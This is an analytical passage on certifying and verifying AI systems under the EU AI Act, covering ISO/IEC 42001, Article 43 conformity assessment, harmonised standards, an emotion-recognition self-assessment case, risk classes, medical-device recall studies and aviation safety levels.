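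- Who did the examining, and who paid them? A company can also issue a certificate to itself.
- On what evidence? Some certifiers test the product and others only read about it.
- For which version? The seller may have replaced the model since.
- Until when? A certificate without an end date may describe a company or product as it was years ago.

The answers are usually in the certificate's statement of scope and the report behind it. If the seller won't provide them, the employer should treat the logo as advertising.

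### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppose the logo in the invented company's brochure refers to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI, which dates from December 2023. The employer would get these answers:

| Question | Answer for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|
| What did the certifier examine? | The company's management of AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records |
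| Against which standard? | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which sets no error limit for any product |
| Who did the examining? | A certification body, ideally an accredited one |
| On what evidence? | Documents, interviews and samples of records |
| For which version? | None, because the certificate does not cover a product |
| Until when? | Usually three years, with a shorter audit each year |

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists it as published. An employer can ask whether the certifier is accredited on the basis of this standard. The employer should also read the certificate's scope, because a company with several offices or products may have certified only some of them.

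The certifier checks the company's procedures, not the tool's results. If the company found that its tool wrongly rejected 20% of qualified women aged 40 or over, recorded the problem and accepted the risk under its own criteria, it might well keep the certificate.

One advantage of a management certificate over a product certificate is that it covers how the company tests its updates, so it remains relevant when the tool changes. If the company updates its tool every month, a certificate for one version is soon out of date. An employer would ideally have both, but the test report for the current version is more important.

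ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act either. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that requirement. It therefore asked Europe's standards organisations to write a new standard.

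### Who assesses a system under Article 43

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries it out. In some cases the assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to do such assessments.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
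|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including hiring tools | The provider alone, whether or not there are harmonised standards |
| Annex III, point 1: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider alone or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, "common specifications"; otherwise a notified body |
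| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The maker of the hiring tool would therefore assess itself. It has to check that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the tool's technical documentation shows compliance with the high-risk requirements, and that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU requirements. No outsider needs to see the tool, although the authorities can demand the documentation later.

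An employer can tell from the mark whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because the body's identification number must then follow the letters "CE". A hiring tool's mark will normally have no number, which means the provider has self-certified that the tool complies.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can see the training and test data when it needs them, but can demand access to the trained model only if other reasonable means have failed. Its certificate lasts at most four years for systems listed in Annex III. A provider that substantially modifies the system needs a new assessment, whichever assessment route it used before.

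Notified bodies may assess only the kinds of AI for which a state has designated them. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union added a list of codes for these kinds, such as AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video. A provider or customer can use the codes to check whether a notified body is working outside its designation.

The amendments also clarified the rules for AI in regulated products. Some manufacturers may avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. If their product contains high-risk AI, they can still do so only if they have also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Bodies that already certify such products may assess the AI in them for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January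 2028.

Under the Act, a hiring tool needs no outside examiner, even though it can keep people out of work, while an emotion-recognition system may need one. The legislators explained in the preamble that they limited outside assessment at first because existing certifiers had experience mainly with product safety. The difference therefore does not imply that hiring tools are less dangerous. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III.

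### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation has written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, since it is then up to the authorities to disprove conformity.

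Suppose a regulator doubts that the invented company manages its tool's risks properly. If no standard has been cited, the company has to explain why its own method satisfies Article 9. If the company says it followed a cited standard on risk management, the regulator has to show that the company did not follow it or that the tool breaks the law anyway.

An account published by the European Ombudsman of how the system works describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". This is true at the moment of sale but misleading about what the presumption proves, because an authority can still overturn it.

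Under the European Commission's request to the standards organisations, the presumption also applies to a system that follows a cited standard only for the requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and a buyer who hears that a tool "meets the European AI standard" should check that annex first.

### The first cited standard and the missing ones

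The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. By early December 2026, it appeared to have cited only one, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

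| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German consultation closed in November 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft in July 2026 |
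| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |

The July entries come from Portail Qualité, and the letters "pr" mark a draft. Some documents in the series will not create a presumption even when finished. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned information-only guide to how the standards fit together.

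CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the new standard a major step towards a practical framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity, though it is a step mainly for organisations. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, which includes chapters on verification, data management, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. "Quality" in that draft means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. Because the standard is for every sector, it cannot set a maximum error rate for hiring tools. If the invented company follows the standard, it gains a presumption about its quality management but none about the tool's accuracy or treatment of older women.

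The other standards are late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If the consultation on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version.

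This saves time, but a flaw that somebody points out during the consultation could remain in the first version, and the authorities would have to presume that companies following that version comply. The European Ombudsman's request for more transparency about how these standards are developed is therefore reasonable.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from consultation draft to citation. At that pace, the Commission might cite the risk-management standard in the second half of 2027, leaving companies very little time to apply it before the rules for hiring tools take effect that December. Most of the other drafts would probably come later.

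### An emotion-recognition system that certified itself

Companies can use other checklists until the standards are finished. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) tests this approach on RIOT, an art installation. A visitor watches a film while a webcam records their face, and the story changes according to the emotion the software detects.

They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a long questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor collects documents and test results and uses them to argue that the system meets the criteria. Fraunhofer wrote the catalogue before the AI Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard.

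The installation's original software was no longer under development, so the team rebuilt its model and tested the copy. The model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise. Nobody had recorded the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in its training pictures, so the team could not test it for fairness. The team therefore built a larger model, added a third collection of pictures and labelled the people in them with the help of other software. It also trained the model on altered pictures, such as darkened ones and faces partly hidden by simulated head coverings.

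| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Stated confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 45.61% |
| Legal class | High-risk | High-risk |

The improved model passed on reliability and fairness. The minimum for overall accuracy was 60%. Autischer and colleagues assessed only these two of the six subjects, partly because they lacked time. They note that an independent certifier would have provided further validation.

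The accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The first comes from the old collection's validation pictures, which developers use for checks during training, and the second from the new collection's test pictures. The team had also halved the number of calm faces, which changed the mix of emotions. The new model is probably better, but some of the 14-point gain may come from the change of pictures. Running both models on the new test pictures would have settled this.

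#### What the confidence figures mean

A model that divides its confidence evenly among four emotions gives each 25%, so 27% is close to the lowest possible confidence for a top answer. Autischer and colleagues also report an entropy of 1.38. Entropy measures how evenly a model's confidence is spread, and its maximum for four categories is ln 4, about 1.39. The old model's confidence scores therefore showed almost complete uncertainty, even though its answers were right about twice as often as random guesses would be.

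Autischer and colleagues conclude that the old model was undependable and that its accuracy figure had hidden this. They may be right, but the low confidence could also be partly an artefact. They trained the old model with a method that rewards the right proportions among its four output numbers and ignores their size. Developers usually convert such numbers into confidence with a formula called softmax, which is sensitive to size. If the model gives 0.1 to one emotion and 0 to the other three, its confidence is

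e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3) ≈ 27%

If all four numbers were 50 times as large, the model would choose the same emotion with a confidence of

e^5 / (e^5 + 3) ≈ 98%

Autischer and colleagues do not state which formula they used, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is correct, much of the rise in the model's confidence came from a change in how that confidence is expressed.

The new figure raises the opposite concern. If a model's confidence averages 78.7% over all its answers and only 68.19% of them are right, it is overconfident by about 10 points. But it is unclear which answers the 78.7% covers. Autischer and colleagues describe the old 27% as the confidence "even for correct predictions", and they compare the new figure with it directly. If both figures cover only correct answers, the new model may not be overconfident at all. Its average confidence over all answers would match its accuracy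 if its wrong answers averaged about 46%:

0.6819 × 78.7% + 0.3181 × 46% ≈ 68.3%

The published figures therefore don't establish overconfidence. To check for it, a certifier would group the answers by stated confidence and see whether, for example, about 80% of those given with 80% confidence are right. In the self-assessment, higher confidence instead counted as an improvement, so a model that was always certain would score best on that measure, however often it was wrong.

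#### How it passed despite its results for older people

The model was right for more than 68% of people under 70 but only 45.61% of those aged 70 or over. It passed because the 60% minimum applied to its accuracy across all ages. If 2% of the test pictures showed people in the oldest group, the model could have got every one wrong and still reached about 67% overall.

The 45.61% accuracy figure for older people is uncertain. It could come from as few as 57 pictures, with 26 right answers. In that case, the true accuracy for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 58%, all of which is below the 60% minimum.

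Autischer and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They could not find more pictures of older people, and they did not regard older people as the installation's main audience. They write that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. Yet in their summary of the assessment, they describe the gaps between groups as within acceptable limits in every category they tested. That fits the gap of 3.56 points between women and men, but it is hard to reconcile with the gap of more than 22 points between age groups.

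In an art installation, a misread face leads to the wrong film scene, so a lenient limit may be reasonable. But somebody may reuse the certified model elsewhere, and the words "passed on fairness" would badly mislead a care home that wanted software to notice when residents were frightened. The certificate should state the excluded group as prominently as the result.

#### Whether the law would accept this self-assessment

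The system was classified as high-risk both before and after the improvements because point 1(c) of Annex III lists emotion recognition. Neither the higher accuracy nor the poor result for older people affected its classification.

Article 43 would not allow the provider to rely on self-assessment for such a system while there are no harmonised standards or common specifications for the technical requirements. EN 18286 does not meet this need because it covers the provider's quality management. If nothing changed before December 2027, a provider launching this system after that date would need a notified body to assess it.

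The exercise was still useful because the team had to look for data it lacked to answer the questionnaire, and the tests exposed problems that the earlier documents had not shown. A company can use such a catalogue to improve a product and prepare for the legal procedure. The maker of the hiring tool could do the same, and it will be allowed to assess itself even if no further standard appears.

### Certificates based on outcomes

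RIOT's certificate covered how well the model labelled pictures, but not whether visitors had a better experience because the film reacted to them. In a July 2026 paper for the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on what happens to people when a system is in use.

Such a certificate would use evidence from the deployed system throughout its life and cover benefits as well as harms. The certifier would have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The results would let buyers rank systems and be simple enough for people without technical training to use.

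Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow parts of this design from other fields. Medicine grades evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels of certificate and does not require a building to do well on everything. SOC 2, a standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data, is voluntary but spread because large customers began to require it of suppliers. An AI company could start with a basic certificate and earn a higher one as it gathered better evidence of benefit.

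For the hiring tool, a certifier might randomly choose which vacancies to fill using the tool, then count how many recruits in each group were doing well a year later. Suppose the share was 70% without the tool and 76% with it. The certifier would need about 850 recruits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. That is too many for a small employer, but a certifier could combine results from many employers.

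The trial would take more than a year, and by then the company would probably have released a new version of the tool, so the certificate would be strong evidence about a product no longer on sale. The trial would also measure only the benefit to employers, while the people with most to lose are the applicants whom the tool rejects. The certifier would have to follow some of them too, or have recruiters judge a sample of the rejected applications.

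Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply to the objection that companies cannot yet measure all this. They argue that leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers mainly need to standardise and check. The lowest level would use this existing evidence, and requirements would rise as methods improved. The reply is convincing only for the lowest level, because much of this evidence consists of pre-release tests and internal documents, which they themselves consider inadequate kinds of evidence. A small company that makes hiring tools may not have even these records.

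The levels also create a risk that buyers will notice the logo and ignore the level. A company with a basic certificate would then get most of the commercial benefit without showing any good outcomes. Partial credit could also let good privacy make up for unfair rankings. The proposal partly guards against this by setting a minimum standard for risk below all the levels. The RIOT case shows that this minimum must apply to each group of people separately.

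Others may object that binding law is the more legitimate way to control dangerous products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law should set the minimum, but they see certification as a way to inform buyers while legislators are still at work. They point to Connecticut's pilot programme for independent verification, which the governor signed into law in June 2026. The long delay to the EU's high-risk rules also supports their view of certification.

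They think the most practical objection is that buyers may not care, because price and convenience often matter more to them. They propose building certificates into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks, as happened with SOC 2. This could work, but a buyer who demands a certificate only to satisfy a purchasing rule has little reason to read it. Sellers would then look for the cheapest and quickest certifier.

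### The PIP breast implants

Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that the industry can capture certifiers, but they do not examine a certification scheme that failed. In one of Europe's best-known failures, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) spent years filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants.

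EU law required a notified body to assess such implants, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV approved the company's quality system, examined its design documents, and visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. PIP's founder later admitted to police that his staff had hidden the evidence from the inspectors. TÜV did not test the implants themselves or check the company's purchase records.

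The French medical regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A French court convicted the founder of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV. She argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts have since found TÜV negligent, while TÜV has maintained that PIP deceived it as well.

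PIP's certificate would have done well on most of the six questions. It concerned a specific product, referred to EU law, had not expired and came from a well-known outside body. Only the question about evidence would have exposed its weakness, which was that nobody had opened an implant and analysed the gel.

This is a problem for any proposal that relies mainly on independence. TÜV did not belong to PIP, but PIP chose and paid it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not settle who would pay their certifiers, but they propose public-interest governance, independent oversight, openness about methods and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same conclusions. Openness might have helped, since a doctor could have learned that TÜV never tested the gel. Comparing certifiers would have helped less, because if they had all relied on the same false documents, they would all have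 reached the same wrong conclusion.

The best defense of outcome-based certification is that ruptured implants led to the inspection that exposed PIP, and a certifier that had collected surgeons' reports might have acted years earlier. But women had to be harmed before there was anything to report. Hiring tools also have no equivalent of the surgeon who sees the ruptured implant, since a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the tool made a mistake.

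Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and allows them to run more tests, but it does not require unannounced visits. The Act doesn't require a notified body for a hiring tool.

A voluntary certifier could adopt the stricter practice cheaply by buying access to the hiring tool as an ordinary customer, without telling the company, and resubmitting the CVs from the original examination. If the tool is supposed to give the same CV the same score every time, any difference in the scores would show that customers were not getting the version the certifier had approved.

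## Deciding whether a risk class can replace verification

Testing a hiring tool, auditing its maker and monitoring the tool after sale all cost money, while anyone can look up its risk class for free. A buyer or regulator may therefore be tempted to rely on the class instead, especially since EU law on high-risk systems often uses the word "trustworthy".

### The conflation argument

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and only about AI in public services, which citizens often cannot avoid using. Their argument has roughly four premises:

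1. The EU wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more, and hopes to achieve this by making AI trustworthy.
2. The Act treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
3. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the Act leaves most of these judgements to AI developers.
4. Trustworthiness takes continuing checks, communication and accountability, and it depends on the institution that uses a system as well as on the system.

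Laux and colleagues conclude that it is futile to label a complex AI system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale. Suppose a city buys software that picks out benefit claims for fraud investigators. The developer may have good grounds for judging the risks acceptable, but the city may still refuse to explain its decisions or correct its mistakes. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. The authorities stopped using it after widespread criticism.

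The premise about trust fits the EU's early policy better than the final law. In 2020 the Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding back the use of AI, but *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. The argument does not need this premise, because the other three premises concern trustworthiness. Evidence about trust is also a poor guide to trustworthiness. In a Japanese experiment that Laux and colleagues review, more people trusted an AI-assisted care plan when told that a human was still involved in the decision. A developer could exploit this by adding a human overseer who never changes a decision.

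The claim that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk is partly right. The proposal called for a conformity assessment to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and the sentence remains in the final Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 123* reproduces it). Somebody must also have judged the remaining risk acceptable. But in *Recital 64*, also in the preamble, the legislators expect the same high level of trustworthiness to come from mandatory requirements, including good data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and risk management. The Act therefore requires more than acceptable risk, though somebody still has to judge how much accuracy or oversight is acceptable.

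The premise about developers is the strongest, because the company that profits from each sale of a hiring tool is also the first to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

The last premise is true of trustworthiness, but it only partly counts against the Act. Article 9, as published on the European Commission's website, describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts for the system's whole life and uses data collected after sale. The Act draws a sharp line between systems that may go on sale and systems that may not, but any licensing authority has to do that. A driving examiner must pass or fail each learner, although driving skill comes in degrees and changes with time. The point about institutions is a stronger criticism, because nothing the maker of a hiring tool does before sale can show that an employer will listen to rejected applicants.

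The argument therefore holds in a modest form. A provider's judgement that its risks are acceptable does not show that its system is trustworthy, much less that the organisation using the system is.

### What the high-risk class is for

A defender of the Act can reply that the high-risk class is meant to identify systems that need scrutiny, not to approve them. Similarly, a doctor who orders a scan takes the patient's symptoms seriously but doesn't yet know what the scan will find.

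Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, describe the risk classes as part of a mechanism for assigning "proxies of trustworthiness". A proxy is a requirement that people can rely on when they cannot examine a system themselves. A patient cannot evaluate diagnostic software, but can rely to some extent on the provider's duties, the hospital's procedures and the authorities' supervision. The class determines which proxies apply, and those able to check the system share the work.

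This is a good account of what the class does, and it shows why "high-risk" is neither praise nor condemnation. It does not answer Laux and colleagues, who mainly criticise the judgement of acceptability that comes after classification. A proxy is also only as good as the evidence behind it. Ho and Caals themselves give the example of a healthcare facility with complete and up-to-date procedures, which people may still have reason to distrust if they doubt that the staff will follow them. They also consider the standard proxies inadequate for systems still on trial in regulatory sandboxes, where new AI is tested under an authority's supervision.

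If the reply is right that "high-risk" means only that certain duties apply, then "minimal-risk" means only that those duties do not apply. A diagram in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) labels the lowest group "not regulated". Nobody has had to examine the systems in this group, so being in it is no evidence that a system works.

### The case for classification

Risk classes are useful because nobody can check everything. Ho and Caals observe that no one has the resources for an intensive evaluation each time they rely on something, and the same is true of regulators.

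Suppose an authority supervises 5,000 AI systems, of which 500 are high-risk, and can examine 50 a year. One system in ten has a serious hidden fault, whatever its class. Such a fault does €1 million of harm in a high-risk system and €1,000 of harm in any other, and the examiners always find it in time. If the authority chooses 50 systems at random, it will examine about 5 high-risk systems and 45 others. On average it will prevent

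0.5 × €1,000,000 + 4.5 × €1,000 = €504,500

of harm. If it examines only high-risk systems, it will find five faults on average and prevent €5 million of harm, about ten times as much.

The class achieves this by indicating where a fault would do the most damage. It contains no information about which systems are faulty, because the fault rate is the same in both groups. The authority's priorities are sensible, but they give no assurance to an employer whose own tool is among the 450 high-risk systems that nobody examined, about 45 of which are faulty.

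People can therefore use a risk class to decide what to check first. Checking would be unnecessary only if the worst system in the class could do no more than tolerable harm, or if membership of the class closely predicted how a system behaves.

### Small harms and very many users

Many systems are so harmless that testing them would waste money. If a program suggests ugly colours for a living room, the owner can ignore them. But the lowest risk class also contains systems with enormous numbers of users.

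Consider an invented spam filter with 100 million users. In a given year, 5% of them receive an email inviting them to a job interview, and the filter discards one such invitation in 1,000. The number of people who miss an invitation is

100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 5,000

When a spam filter wrongly blocks an email about a job, the applicant loses a chance of that job, probably without ever learning why. The same kind of harm justifies stricter rules for hiring tools, but the spam filter is still classed as minimal-risk, however many people use it.

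Whether this harm is tolerable depends on who is deciding. Each user has a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing an invitation this year, and may reasonably use the filter without testing it. A regulator has to consider all 5,000 people. A faulty update would also reach all the users of one program on the same day, whereas a thousand separate programs with the same total number of users would be unlikely to fail together.

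To know that the worst case is tolerable, we need upper limits on both the harm to each person and the number of people affected. The minimal-risk class provides neither, because it consists of whatever uses are left after legislators list the ones that worry them. Laux and colleagues point out that public services for parents would not have counted as high-risk under the proposal. But a council's chatbot could do serious harm if it gave thousands of new parents bad advice.

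Checking a minimal-risk system can take little work. By the zero-failure rule, if about 3,000 varied test invitations all get through, that would show at 95% confidence that the filter discards fewer than one in 1,000. A computer could send them in an afternoon. The regulator does not need to audit the whole company to rule out this harm.

### What medical-device recalls show

The other condition is that the class predicts behaviour. Hiring tools do not meet it, because good and bad ones share a class. The class also stays the same when a system improves, as it did for the emotion-recognition installation.

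Medical devices are a fairer test, because the United States sorts them into classes and keeps records of recalls. Its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts tongue depressors in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III, the riskiest. The class largely determines how a device reaches the market. Class II devices usually go through 510(k) clearance, while class III devices need premarket approval.

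Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,556 devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. They compared the two procedures, which makes the results a good but imperfect guide to differences between classes II and III. (Confusingly, the FDA numbers recalls the other way round, so a class I recall is the gravest.)

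| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual device class | II, moderate risk | III, high risk |
| What the maker must show | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which takes a clinical trial |
| Devices in the study | 28,246 | 310 |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
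| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The class clearly gives some information about recalls. At any given time, high-risk devices (those with premarket approval) were 2.7 times as likely as the others to have their first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have their first class I recall. But a hospital could not have relied on the class to predict whether a particular device would be recalled. About two-thirds of the high-risk devices had no recall in nine years, while one in eight of the others had at least one.

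The devices that had to pass the stricter procedure had more recalls, so a buyer who expected that procedure to mean fewer recalls would have been wrong. Dubin and colleagues note that these devices are riskier by definition and that their makers more often have to study them after approval. A recall rate therefore reflects how dangerous the devices are and how hard people look for faults, as well as how well companies make them.

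Part of the gap may come from how the FDA keeps records. A company that significantly changes a 510(k) device must apply again, and the changed version counts as a new device. A company that changes a device with premarket approval can file a supplement, and any recall that results counts against the original. One "device" in the right-hand column may therefore be a family of products, with more chances of a recall.

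Raw counts can easily give the opposite result. About 97% of the recalled devices had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99% of all the devices. Some earlier studies had found 510(k) devices more prone to recalls, in one case by a factor of 11.5. Dubin and colleagues think these studies did not properly account for the number of devices or their time on the market.

Recall rates also differ widely between products that went through the same procedure. In the study, 16.1% of radiology devices, nearly all of which had 510(k) clearance, had a recall, compared with only 2.6% of physical medicine devices, all of which had that clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports a recall rate of 6.2% for 510(k) devices in plastic surgery between 2008 and 2023, compared with 11.4% for all other 510(k) devices.

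#### Recalls of AI devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices are in class II. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts more than 878 AI devices that the FDA had authorised in that class by March 2024. Because these devices share a class, it cannot explain any differences in how well they turn out.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices, 60 of which had at least one recall. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

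Lee and colleagues then compared devices according to whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on existing patient data. After adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and the period of FDA clearance, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, this ratio would mean recalls for about 10% of those without it.

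A newer study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices, 43 of which had a recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of the threefold difference between the first two rows disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). The two ranges overlap almost completely. Whether the product included hardware made a much larger difference than whether it had a study.

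The adjusted figures may understate the value of clinical studies, though. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users reported after the device went on sale. If devices without a proper study cause more of these problems, and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the harm from lacking a study. Only 43 devices were recalled, which is too few to settle the question.

Neither study measured the effect of risk class, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it could matter. The studies also can't show that validation prevents recalls, because a careful company may both run better studies and build better products. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. They suggest investor pressure to launch quickly as an explanation, but it may instead be that large companies have more customers to notice faults.

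The absence of a recall proves little about quality. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that evidence gaps can pass from one device to the next under the 510(k) procedure, because a new device only has to match an older one that may itself lack a good trial. Software that makes diagnoses slightly worse could stay on sale for years if nobody measures what happens to patients.

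These studies give a hospital good reason to ask whether anyone has tested a device on patients, and what the test found, rather than infer the answers from the device's class. A class can predict behaviour better if membership depends on a test, as with OpenAI's Critical level, but then somebody has already done the verification.

### Safety levels in aviation and industry

Aviation engineers use classes to decide how much evidence they need. As Levy and Perl explain, engineers first analyse each function of an aircraft under a guideline called ARP 4754, to determine how bad a failure would be and how improbable it must therefore be. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels that correspond to the severity of a failure:

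| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

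Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is slow and its nose is high. At level C, one test that sets off the alarm is enough, because it runs the statement. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three cases: slow with the nose high, fast with the nose high, and slow with the nose level.

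A level A label obliges the developer to produce more evidence about the software, and more of that evidence has to satisfy someone other than the person who wrote the code. The label itself is not evidence that the software is good. Level E is the only level that replaces verification of the software, and engineers may assign it only after analysing the function and concluding that its failure would not affect safety. That analysis properly checks the condition about tolerable harm, whereas an AI system can be minimal-risk in the EU without any such analysis.

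The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that rarely acts, such as an emergency valve, each level sets a limit on how often it may fail when needed. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to that limit.

| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted failure rate | Trials without failure to show this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
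| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the company can accept at most one explosion in 5,000 years. The emergency valve can then fail at most once in 500 emergencies, a requirement that puts the valve at level 2. Higher levels also require stricter development methods and more independent assessors.

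All this depends on assigning the right class. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and let the system act on the readings of a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. Levy and Perl write that no recorded commercial crash was due to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That may still be true, because the 737 MAX's software did what its specification required. The specification and the hazard rating were wrong, and testing the code further against that specification would not have exposed either mistake.

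The AI Act uses only part of this approach. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not specify how many cases to test or how independent the tester must be. Sector standards could specify both. For example, a standard for hiring tools might accept the provider's own test for a tool used by a small employer, but require an independent test for one that screens a million people a year.

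### What a check is worth

Suppose an employer will use the invented hiring tool on 10,000 qualified applicants. A good tool wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 200 people. A bad tool in the same risk class wrongly rejects 10%, or 1,000 people, which is 800 more.

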